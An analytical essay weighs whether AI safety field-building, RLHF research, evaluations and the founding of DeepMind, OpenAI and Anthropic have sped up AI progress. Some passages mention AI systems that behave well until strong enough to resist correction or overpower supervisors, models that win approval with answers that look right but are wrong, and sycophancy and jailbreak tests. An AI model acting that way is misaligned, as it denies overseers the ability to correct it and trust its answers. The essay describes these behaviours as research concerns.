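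### Does one safety recruit make up for ten capabilities recruits?

MATS thinks h is far below all of these thresholds. In 2023 Kidd valued one median MATS scholar working on safety at 5 to 10 median capabilities researchers. The MATS comment that gives the 8 to 1 ratio suggests that one new safety researcher probably makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, though 10 "isn't crazy". That puts h between 0.01 and 0.1. On those numbers, MATS would do more good than harm even in the bottom row of the table.

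The main argument for a low h is that safety is neglected, so an extra person makes more difference there. In a comment on Bergal's essay, a supporter of MATS illustrated this with invented numbers. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and 500 more people joined each group, the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half the recruits went into capabilities.

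Safety depends on how much useful safety work people finish before dangerous systems arrive, not on the ratio alone. Suppose those systems are ten years away, and the programme increases the number of safety researchers from 1,000 to 1,500. Suppose it also adds 5 per cent more capabilities researchers, which makes progress 5 per cent faster. Without the programme, safety researchers do 10,000 researcher-years of work. With it, they have only 10 ÷ 1.05 = 9.5 years, but do about 14,300 researcher-years, which is over 40 per cent more.

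For small changes, this model makes h equal to the number of safety researchers divided by the number of capabilities researchers, which here is 0.1. The real ratio may be similar. Four frontier companies together have more than 11,000 employees, about ten times the estimated size of the safety field, although many of those employees aren't researchers. So neglectedness gives decent support to the claim that one safety recruit makes up for ten capabilities recruits. The claim that one makes up for 100 needs further assumptions, and the comment includes no calculation for it.

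Some of those assumptions are plausible. Much of the progress in AI has come from larger models and more computing power, so 5 per cent more researchers may speed it up by much less than 5 per cent. Bergal, discussing future grants, expects most capacity-building programmes to add far more to work on catastrophic risks than to capabilities, because so much money and talent now goes into AI for other reasons.

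Other considerations raise h. One of Kidd's reasons in 2023 was that most capabilities researchers worked on "pointless stuff like image generation". That may be true of the median researcher, but not of a MATS graduate who joins a frontier company to train its main AI model. The model also treats all safety research as interchangeable, so that 1,500 people can make up for lost time by working in parallel, but some problems may need one discovery before anyone can start on the next. One critic in the same discussion thinks most current alignment research is useless, as most work in any field is. If he is right, the typical safety recruit adds very little useful research to offset the harm.

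Even so, most of these objections would have to be very strong to raise h from 0.1 to 8. The neglectedness argument looks sound for an ordinary graduate in an ordinary job.

### When a few people matter more than the average

Founders are harder to include in this calculation. In the example above, suppose one of the 500 capabilities recruits starts a company that halves the time left. The 1,500 safety researchers then do 7,500 researcher-years of work in five years, fewer than the 10,000 that 1,000 people would have done without the programme, even though the headcount ratio is still 7 to 1. Some critics think this happened with the founding of the frontier companies, and that the harm outweighs everything else field-building has done.

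A more recent case is Mechanize, a start-up that three researchers from the nonprofit Epoch AI launched in 2025 to automate the whole economy. It builds simulated workplaces and data that companies can use to train AI models to do ordinary jobs. Fortune reported that one of the three, Tamay Besiroglu, had co-founded Epoch in 2022 to study the forces behind AI progress. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called him a traitor.

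The accusation assumes the founders had been on her side. Epoch had taken money from Open Philanthropy and advertised for donations and staff on a forum that many safety researchers read. But one of the three, Matthew Barnett, had argued openly against the usual case for AI risk, and Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said he too had grown more sceptical as he learned more. Epoch's data had still been useful to people who were very worried about AI, and the *AI 2027* scenario drew on it. Anyone who counted all Epoch's staff as additions to AI safety was misclassifying some of them well before they left. It isn't known whether the three would have started such a company without their time at Epoch, or how much Mechanize has sped anything up.

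A few people may account for most of the effect, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, concludes that an average over all capacity-building isn't much use. He thinks some of it is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. His rough test is whether a programme mostly sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI, or to places that reward helping others understand what is happening. A funder applying this test would look first at where a programme's most ambitious graduates go. The funder would also have to count Apollo Research and the other safety organisations that MATS alumni have founded, since exceptional people can matter just as much for safety.

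### Safety staff who join frontier companies

Habryka's test also gives reason to doubt some of the successes that the surveys count. The surveys count a MATS graduate on Anthropic's alignment team as working on safety, but the graduate's employer is racing to build more capable models.

The usual argument for joining an AI company is that it gives safety researchers access to resources and people. 80,000 Hours points out that company researchers may have stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than outside researchers, and that someone who designs a company's safety procedures can work directly with the people who must follow them. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, which a researcher wrote before joining a company's safety team, adds that an insider learns how companies develop and release models in practice, and can better predict what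 they will do next.

The value of access to a company's newest models depends on the research. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that people outside the companies produce excellent work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, using freely available models that would have been at the frontier a year or so earlier. Research on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one needs the newest systems more. Influence over a company is not a dependable reason to join it either, and 80,000 Hours advises people to treat the chance to change a company's culture as a bonus.

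Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in late 2025, after nearly seven years, to help Anthropic write the specification for how its Claude models should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he says that Anthropic seems to him a notably better place for this work than the alternatives, and that his background and skills suit the work especially well. He guesses that Anthropic does more good than harm. But he also puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk.

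Carlsmith takes seriously the complaint that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. Concentration can make people think alike and discourage them from criticising Anthropic, and it leaves the field exposed if that one company goes wrong. He accepts that joining Anthropic makes this concentration worse. To protect his independence, he agreed with Anthropic that he could publish his views without its approval, except when writing about his work there. He still expects informal pressure. By contrast, until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed.

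High pay makes these jobs harder to refuse and to leave. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000. Open Philanthropy probably pays much less, though the commenter withdrew a comparison with the $184,000 listed for its fifth-highest-paid employee in 2023, because the public filing left out many of its staff. Much of the pay at Anthropic is in shares, so the people who assess its models have a financial interest in the result. Carlsmith decided to accept the shares for now, partly for what he could donate and partly for his own security, and admits that they create a conflict of interest.

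Some of that money may return to independent organisations. An Anthropic employee said in the same discussion that the company adds three shares for each one that early employees donate, on up to half their holding, and matches later employees' donations one for one, on up to a quarter of theirs. These donations could fund many jobs outside the company, but they could also make Anthropic's critics dependent on gifts that gain value when the company does.

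Whether a researcher's move from a nonprofit to a company helps safety research overall depends on who replaces her at the nonprofit and whom the company would otherwise have hired. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her work is worth 1 at the nonprofit and 1.5 at the company. Her replacement at the nonprofit does work worth 0.7, and the company would otherwise have hired someone whose work was worth 1.35. The company gains 0.15 and the nonprofit loses 0.3, so safety research loses 0.15 overall, even though she is doing better work than before. If the company would otherwise have left the post empty, the same move adds 1.2. Experienced researchers who can supervise others are scarce, so the nonprofit's loss is quite likely to be large when one of them leaves.

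There is little evidence on the overall flow. In the January interview Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year, while FAR.AI, an independent research nonprofit, was doubling. If two teams started at the same size and grew at those rates, the faster-growing one would be more than twice as large after two years. But some people move to independent organisations instead. Two of Carlsmith's colleagues at Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, left in 2025 for Forethought and Redwood Research.

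Some people also leave the companies in protest. Several safety-focused employees resigned from OpenAI in spring 2024. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher had quit that September because he believed his employer and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly. He had seen three years of the company's work, which gives his warning more weight than an outsider's. Such cases show that some people keep their independence inside a company. But public resignations can't show how common it is for people's views to drift slowly towards their employer's, because people don't announce that kind of change.

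### What other causes lose

A commenter on Bergal's essay asked why someone with ten years' experience feeding homeless people or working in public health should switch to AI safety. The commenter had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to switch, whatever their skills or interests.

Kairos supports university AI safety groups and runs a research mentoring programme. It has tried to word its decision emails to prompt applicants to consider other work if it may suit them better, without discouraging capable people who doubt themselves. A reply describing this practice also mentioned two doctors who had moved from public health to AI risk and were doing exceptional work. The example shows that doctors who make this move can be good at AI safety, but not what their patients or former colleagues lost.

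The break-even rule can include this loss. If a recruit's earlier work was worth a fifth as much as the new work, each safety recruit adds 0.8 instead of 1, and the threshold at 8 to 1 falls from 8 to 6.4. The deduction is smaller if the old employer finds a good replacement. Choosing the fraction is hard because it means comparing lives saved now with a small change in the chance of a future catastrophe. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years will set the fraction near zero. People who doubt the danger is real may think the old job was worth more than the new one, which would make every such recruit a net loss.

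Research fellowships like MATS probably take little talent from other causes, since most fellows come from technical degrees and many would otherwise have gone into industry. Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, had expected to work in finance and nearly accepted a job at a trading firm. People in the field now say they most need experienced managers, operations staff and policy specialists. Programmes that recruit them are likely to take more from other causes, because many of them already do useful work elsewhere.

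## Does safety research speed up AI progress?

Safety research can itself advance AI capabilities. It may make a model more useful, so its developer earns more and can spend more on the next one. It may also produce methods and software that other people reuse. A published test of a skill gives developers a target. Evidence that AI may soon be dangerous is usually also evidence that it may soon be powerful, which interests investors as well as regulators.

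Companies say that safety helps sales. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune in December 2025 that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses, which "value trust and reliability". He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, since a bank would probably not buy a chatbot that insults its customers.

So some safety research probably does speed up development. The most detailed argument about how much concerns RLHF.

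### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. It can then continue a document, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully. Developers usually go on to train it to imitate good answers written by people, a step called supervised fine-tuning. RLHF comes after that:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people rank them.
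2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It gives each answer a score.
3. The first model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model's original behaviour.

A common way to connect scores with rankings is the formula

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

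If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance is 50 per cent. A one-point lead raises it to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the rankings as well as possible. The reward model can then score huge numbers of answers that nobody has read, which is useful because human judgement is slow and expensive.

RLHF rewards answers that people approve of, and people make mistakes, so a model can earn a high score with an answer that looks right but is wrong. A more capable model may be better at producing such answers. RLHF is therefore at best a partial solution to making AI do what people want.

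RLHF is also good for business, because customers pay for answers they like. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog post about an early RLHF model from OpenAI, recommends the technique even to people who care only about capabilities. People liked the answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as much as those from a model with 175 billion, about 135 times as many, although the small model stored less knowledge.

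### Christiano's defence of his work

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people, perhaps with AI assistance, to judge a system's actions and train it towards those they rated well. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because people can't always foresee an action's consequences, and because a system might behave well only until it was strong enough to stop anyone correcting it.

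Before 2017, however, most machine-learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought human judgements were too expensive to train on, so they took no interest in these deeper problems. He wanted a working version of RLHF that would let people study the failures and test remedies. One such remedy is debate, where AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge the answer. Debate needs much of the same machinery as RLHF.

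He thinks the practice was valuable in itself. It is hard to persuade anyone to fix a speculative flaw in a method nobody has built, and engineers learn things from a working system that they can't learn by arguing about it. If alignment researchers avoided every problem whose solution would make AI more useful, he argues, they would have little experience putting ideas into practice when it mattered most.

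He also gave several reasons for thinking the harm was small. Somebody would have developed RLHF eventually, and this became more certain as models improved. Its commercial effect was still minor in early 2023, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Safety researchers are also a small part of the AI workforce and aren't trying to speed up AI progress, so their accidental contribution is probably small unless the details of a case show otherwise.

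Christiano later added what he called a wild guess about his own effect on AI progress. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models probably put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI in those years, but not among the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days.

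He doubts that holding RLHF back would have gained much time, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then increased investment more abruptly once they noticed their mistake. He also expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to dangerous ones, so gaining time early and losing it later would be a poor trade. This is a reasonable argument against a delay that later reverses itself, but his estimate that the rebound would cancel most of the benefit is a guess.

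If others would soon have developed RLHF, Christiano's early start did little good as well as little harm. He partly accepts this. Most of the research that built on RLHF didn't work well with GPT-3, the large model that OpenAI released in 2020, and seems to have started working only with later models. He had expected methods like debate to become interesting with models about 100 times smaller than they turned out to need. He thinks the best argument against the value of his work is that researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on something that worked with smaller models.

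### What was ChatGPT worth?

OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months before Christiano published his defence. Oliver Habryka replied on LessWrong that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT alone had done as much for capabilities research as about $10 billion of extra investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

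Habryka was also unconvinced that others were about to do the same. The only other capabilities-focused company that had built its own RLHF system by then was Anthropic, whose staff overlapped heavily with the original team. And he recalled RLHF researchers telling him, in earlier arguments, that their work might well not happen without them.

Christiano thought Habryka was crediting RLHF with the effects of other changes. OpenAI's models had improved considerably since GPT-3, and ChatGPT was easy to use, designed for conversation, and released to a public that hadn't realised how good language models already were. He expected that a version trained only to imitate good dialogue would have had a very similar reception. He also argued that the public would have realised how good the models were eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months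 after ChatGPT, but it also used RLHF and came from the same company. Its release date is therefore better evidence that the ChatGPT launch made little difference than that RLHF made little difference.

They also disagreed about the likely replacement. Christiano said that John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, would have built RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was partly motivated by safety and might not have worked on it if someone had convinced him that RLHF would mainly help sales. As evidence, Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano's. He was right to ask for this, because a replacement from the same small community doesn't show that the rest of the industry would have developed RLHF or an equivalent.

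A few weeks later Microsoft released a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that became notorious for its aggressive behaviour. One outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that RLHF could determine whether a company can sell a product. Others replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself more than some older models that had no RLHF either. Nobody could tell which explanation was right without knowing how Microsoft had trained it.

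### From dollars to weeks

When Christiano asked how much total investment he had in mind, Habryka estimated that the world would put $200 billion to $500 billion into AI in 2023, including large companies' internal spending. An extra $10 billion would then be a rise of 2 to 5 per cent, which Christiano accepted. He guessed that such a rise would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year.

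Christiano didn't publish a calculation, but he listed what the answer depends on, including how fast investment was growing already and how quickly extra money runs into diminishing returns. A simple model gives similar numbers. Suppose investment grows by a fraction g each year, and dangerous systems arrive when it reaches a certain level. If ChatGPT permanently raised investment by a fraction x, it reaches that level sooner by

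time gained = ln(1 + x) ÷ ln(1 + g) years

| Assumption | Investment up 2 per cent | Investment up 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent rise, investment doubles every year | 10 days | 26 days |
| The same, but money drives only half of progress | 5 days | 13 days |
| Permanent rise, investment grows 25 per cent a year | 32 days | 80 days |
| Rise lasts one year, spending then grows to eight times as much | 1 day | 2 days |

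The last row assumes that progress depends on the total spent so far and that dangerous systems arrive three years later. By then the industry spends $10 billion in a day or two. The result therefore depends most on whether ChatGPT caused a single burst of spending or raised spending permanently. Existing growth matters nearly as much, because a small increase gains little time when investment is already doubling every year.

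Total investment in AI is also uncertain. One commenter thought the large technology companies would together invest only about $50 billion in AI in 2023. An extra $10 billion would be a 20 per cent rise on that figure, although anyone who accepts such a low total should probably reduce the $10 billion too.

Taking all effects into account, Christiano guessed that cancelling the ChatGPT release would have delayed advanced AI by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the extra money went more directly into building very general AI than most investment in the sector did, and he allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had drastically changed the race between companies. If RLHF deserves half the credit, then by his estimate it sped up advanced AI by 4 to 8 weeks.

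These are guesses, and Christiano was defending his own career. But a critic and a defender who began far apart ended up disagreeing about weeks or a few months rather than years. With about 1,100 people in the field, as there were in 2025, losing eight weeks would mean losing about 170 researcher-years of safety work. The true loss could be larger, because the missing weeks fall just before dangerous systems arrive, when the field may be bigger and its experiments more informative. To be worth it, RLHF would need to have saved at least that much effort. It may well have, since much of later alignment research studies or builds on models trained with RLHF, but the benefit depends on how much of that work would have happened without Christiano's early start.

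Habryka was more worried about competition than about timelines. He expected regulation to become much harder with Google and Microsoft both committed to AI. Another commenter suggested instead that large companies might welcome rules their smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

### Scaling work inside a safety team

Christiano thinks the big argument for harm is instead the role that people motivated by safety played in training large language models. Habryka's estimates are consistent with this view. He guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, mostly an increase in size, increased total investment more than the step that produced ChatGPT.

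Several people responsible for that step worked on safety. In a video Anthropic published of its founders talking, one recalled that "the scaling work was done as part of the safety team" Amodei had started at OpenAI. They thought forecasting AI trends would help people take them, and safety, seriously. Another founder said they scaled the models up because the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF.

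Scaling means training larger models with more data and more computing power. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that he and his future co-founders were among the first to recognise, in 2019 and 2020, that scaling made models better at all kinds of mental tasks. They measured the trend when a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train and predicted it would continue.

A forecast like this is useful to anyone deciding how much to spend on a model. Suppose every tenfold increase in computing power cuts a model's prediction error by a tenth. A company that knows this can estimate how good a model will be before paying to train it, and can show investors what a bigger budget would buy. The forecast might persuade governments to prepare and a rival company to build a bigger computer.

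The safety motive seems to have been genuine. In 2019, before ChatGPT was released, Amodei said he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation with people about human values. But the safety researchers were often the same people who were advancing capabilities. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, Anthropic's leaders described a team that was known for GPT-3 and scaling laws and had also published well-known safety papers.

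How much the team sped things up depends on when others would have noticed the same trend. Many universities could afford experiments costing a few thousand dollars, so someone else would probably have run them before long. But Amodei emphasises how unlikely the result seemed at the time, and Google, which had the money and expertise, at first chose not to scale up language models aggressively. It seems quite possible that the discovery would otherwise have come several months later, which would be a larger effect than most of the estimates for RLHF. This excludes any effect of founding Anthropic, which raises the separate question of whether safety concerns created new competitors.

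### Separating safety progress from general progress

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term "safety by association" for the mistake of counting work as safety research just because a safety team did it. They also warn that researchers have a reason to describe capabilities work as safety work when they apply for grants. They want the field to count only differential progress, meaning improvements in safety beyond what a general rise in capabilities would have brought.

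Two of them, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, had proposed in 2022 that researchers judge their work by its effect on the balance between safety and capabilities. In simplified form:

differential progress = gain in safety − (b × gain in general capability)

Here b is the amount by which safety normally improves when general capability rises by one point. Suppose b is 0.5. A method that raises a safety score by 6 points and general capability by 10 adds 6 − 5 = 1 point of differential progress. A method that raises safety by 3 points and leaves capability unchanged adds 3, even though its safety gain is half as large. A funder worried about time would also want to know that the first method added 10 points of capability, which may bring dangerous systems closer even though the method passes the test.

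The 2022 proposal was mostly a philosophical argument. *Safetywashing* adds measurements of how closely common safety tests follow general capability. Ren and colleagues first collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put every test on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. Each model's total on that combination is its capabilities score. The scores ranged from −7.56 for a very small model to 4.85 for one of the largest, and they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the models' results.

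They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means identical rankings, zero means no relation, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, the capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capabilities score |
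|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding social stereotypes | −37.3% |
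| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating back the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The 2024 paper "Safetywashing" found that scores on about half of the AI safety tests it examined were closely correlated with general capability. A company could improve its results on these tests by training a larger model, without doing any specific work on safety. TruthfulQA, for example, ranked the models much as an ordinary test of accuracy would. On some other tests, such as those for sycophancy and weapons knowledge, more capable models did worse, so progress on those would need deliberate work.

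RLHF trains models to give responses people prefer, so tests of those preferences are especially relevant to it. When RLHF raises a model's score on MT-Bench, that alone is little evidence that the model is safer, because the model may only be a better product.

The study compares different models and finds that more capable ones do better on many safety tests. It doesn't measure how far safety research speeds up capabilities. To find out whether a particular safety method makes a model more capable, researchers would apply it to one model and test that model before and after. For example, the Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy across language models, but it can still be a fair way to compare two methods on the same model.

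The correlations are also imprecise, because they are based on at most 26 chat models, several of them from the same families. A measured correlation of 62 per cent could easily reflect a true one of 35 or 80. The correlations can change over time, too. Some tests of resistance to misleading inputs probably measured something distinct from general capability in earlier models, but by 2024 their scores were correlated with it. The models in the study are now more than two years old, and Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis as training methods change.

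They go further and conclude that alignment theory, meaning reasoning from imagined future dangers to present research problems, is a counterproductive guide for the field. Their evidence shows that popular tests of alignment are poor measures of it, but this doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the underlying problem could still be real and important. A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a test is good either, since a useless test can also be unrelated to capability.

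The differential-progress rule looks at immediate results, so it can miss later benefits. Christiano's main argument for RLHF was that it would make later, harder research possible, which a before-and-after test in 2019 would have missed. But researchers can nearly always claim some future benefit, so the rule is still a useful check on those who can't say what their work is supposed to make possible.

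### Do evaluations and forecasts speed up development?

Safety organisations now spend much of their effort on measuring what AI can do. A government can learn from an evaluation that a model can help with a cyberattack. Developers can use the same evaluation to find out which skills their models lack and to check whether the next version is better. Ren and colleagues describe benchmarks as an implicit competition that influences what researchers work on and what funders support.

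The founders' account of scaling at OpenAI is the best evidence that forecasting can speed up AI progress, since the people who measured the trend went on to build larger models themselves. Mechanize is a weaker example, since its founders might have started it even if they had never worked at Epoch AI. The claim that evaluations speed up AI development is still conjecture. The reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much faster capabilities have grown because a safety organisation published a test.

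Such an estimate would be difficult to make. Results on a new test usually rise after publication, but they probably would have risen anyway, and people tend to design tests that models are about to become good at. An evaluator could keep half of the questions secret. If models improved faster on the published half, that would show that the test had led developers to prepare for those questions in particular, but the extra improvement would be of little general use. To find acceleration, the evaluator would have to use unpublished questions to check whether models improve faster at skills that have a prominent public test than at similar skills that have none.

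Until someone does this, the content of a test is the best guide to its risk. A company gains little by advertising that its model knows more about biological weapons. A test of whether a model can complete a long programming project measures something customers will pay for, so a developer has good reason to train for it. But developers have their own measures of such skills, so an outside evaluator may add little.

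Researchers can also build small examples of dangerous behaviour, to study it or to convince sceptics. Christiano recommended this in 2023, and his suggestions included models that behave well until they can overpower their supervisors. A commenter objected that an example would be informative only if the model got its abilities the same way as a future dangerous system, so looking for good examples would mean looking for dangerous capabilities. Christiano replied that researchers could give a weak model a similar motive and a weak supervisor, without making the model more capable. If that works, such research should add little to capabilities, although a vivid demonstration may still attract attention to what AI can do.

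Forecasts can probably accelerate AI less now than they could in 2019, when a few people had noticed that larger models perform better but most of the industry doubted it. Companies now plan their spending around this trend, so they would learn little from another graph of it, though a legislator may learn a good deal more.

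## Did concern about AI risk help to create the companies that now race?

People worried about AI risk helped to start or fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If any of these companies exists only because of them, that company may have sped up AI more than all the AI safety field's fellowships and published research together. Their involvement is well documented, often by the people themselves, but it is much harder to say what would have happened without it.

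### DeepMind

In the 2000s, few investors cared about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the mental work people can. Eliezer Yudkowsky cared about it, and at first he wanted it to arrive sooner. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), Émile Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of the AI safety movement, describes a mailing list that Yudkowsky started in 2001. Its topics included ways to hasten the singularity, the imagined point at which AI begins to redesign itself. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, contributed to the list.

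In 2006 Yudkowsky helped to found the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, with the investor Peter Thiel and the engineer Ray Kurzweil. Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke there in 2010. Hassabis then went to Thiel's house and asked him to back their new company, DeepMind. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) credits Yudkowsky with helping to make this connection and with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders.

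Thiel invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider, which cites the New York Times, though Torres gives $1.85 million. It was DeepMind's first significant investment. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting and opened with a remark about bishops and knights, because he knew Thiel loved chess. Given that determination, he would probably have kept looking for investors if Thiel had refused, but he might have waited longer or raised less.

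Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune from Skype, came to DeepMind by a similar route. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) reports that Yudkowsky won him over in March 2009, during four hours at an airport restaurant. Tallinn became an early investor in DeepMind and joined its board. His part was smaller than critics sometimes suggest, as he missed the first round of funding and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

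### OpenAI

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought that almost nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. A month later Altman proposed a project to create the first general AI, with safety as a "first-class requirement". He also suggested holding back a public letter on regulation until the project was under way. Their emails, later released through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and on OpenAI's blog, are collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

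OpenAI was competing with Google and Facebook before it launched. Musk thought that announcing $100 million in funding would look hopeless next to what those companies were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion instead, and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. On launch day in December, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his researchers large counteroffers. OpenAI had offered its founding team $175,000 each, and the next day it raised each offer by $100,000. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

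Musk and Altman seem to have feared Google's control of AI at least as much as they feared humans losing control of it. Musk said in April 2016 that they had created OpenAI because no single company or person should control such a powerful technology. Some people who shared their worry about catastrophe thought this remedy would make things worse. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted, warned Musk that releasing AI openly might increase the danger. The AI safety movement can therefore be partly responsible for the founders' alarm even if it did not recommend their response.

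In a 2023 tweet, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Altman was in a position to know, but Torres thinks he was partly teasing Yudkowsky for complaining about a race that Yudkowsky had helped to start.

### Open Philanthropy's grant

Open Philanthropy, the AI safety field's largest funder, gave OpenAI $30 million in March 2017, to be spent over three years. In exchange, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing safety and governance. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, because it thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, a company at the frontier would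 have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

The funder also disclosed that Karnofsky lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who advised the funder, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These relationships were a good reason for someone else to check the reasoning, though they don't show that it was wrong.

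The grant was large for the time. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave Yudkowsky's organisation an eighth as much over the same period, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. The first grant was also substantial for OpenAI. In February 2016 Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years, according to an email listed by Tech Emails, an archive of documents from technology companies. The grant came to half that amount each year.

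The grant can't have caused OpenAI's founding, which came 15 months earlier. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, later said that without it OpenAI would most likely have had to raise money again a little sooner. Critics reply that ambitious research depends partly on luck, and that extra money lets a company try more experiments before it must impress new investors. Both views could be right, and neither implies that the grant had a large effect.

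The endorsement may have mattered more than the money if it encouraged people who worried about AI to work at OpenAI. One defender of the grant guessed that such people had made advanced AI arrive six months to three years sooner. He attributed little of this to the grant, since most would have worked there anyway. He still thought the grant had done a lot of good by giving the funder influence over the company.

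### Anthropic

Anthropic has the closest ties to the movement. Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. People who spoke to Semafor said they did so partly because they thought OpenAI wasn't focused enough on safety. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, concluded that they also wanted more control over how AI developed. One of those who left told her they were "on a clock", because each new generation of models would cost more to train and starting later would be harder.

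Tallinn led the first funding round, which raised $124 million, and Torres puts Tallinn's share at $25 million. Moskovitz also invested. About a year later, Sam Bankman-Fried invested $500 million through his cryptocurrency exchange for non-voting shares.

Tallinn said he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". This could work only if another investor would otherwise have put in the money. In that case, Tallinn's investment added little to Anthropic's size, and its value depended on the influence he gained. If nobody else would have invested, he made possible a competitor that would otherwise have started later and smaller, or not at all. He saw this risk and called the founding of Anthropic both a great thing and "proliferation". By April 2023 he thought the strategy had failed, because Anthropic and the other companies he had funded would not sign an open letter asking for a six-month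 pause. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of them.

### The case for harm

The critics' best argument is that anyone who believes somebody will soon build AGI, and that a careless builder could kill everyone, has a reason to build it first. Whenever such people distrust the leading company, they have a reason to start another. Musk and Altman distrusted DeepMind under Google and co-founded OpenAI, and Amodei's group later distrusted OpenAI and left to found Anthropic. Musk signed the pause letter in 2023 and announced another AI company, xAI, four months later.

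Each new company bids for the same researchers and gives the others a reason not to slow down. The movement also provided some of what start-ups find hardest to get. Founders met investors at its conferences, its donors provided early funding, and ambitious people heard from its warnings that AGI might be possible and would matter enormously. Torres concludes that without these people there would probably be no race today. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* wrote more cautiously that work to expand the field has probably been "strongly net negative to date" if the three companies are counted among its effects, and that it isn't clear they should be.

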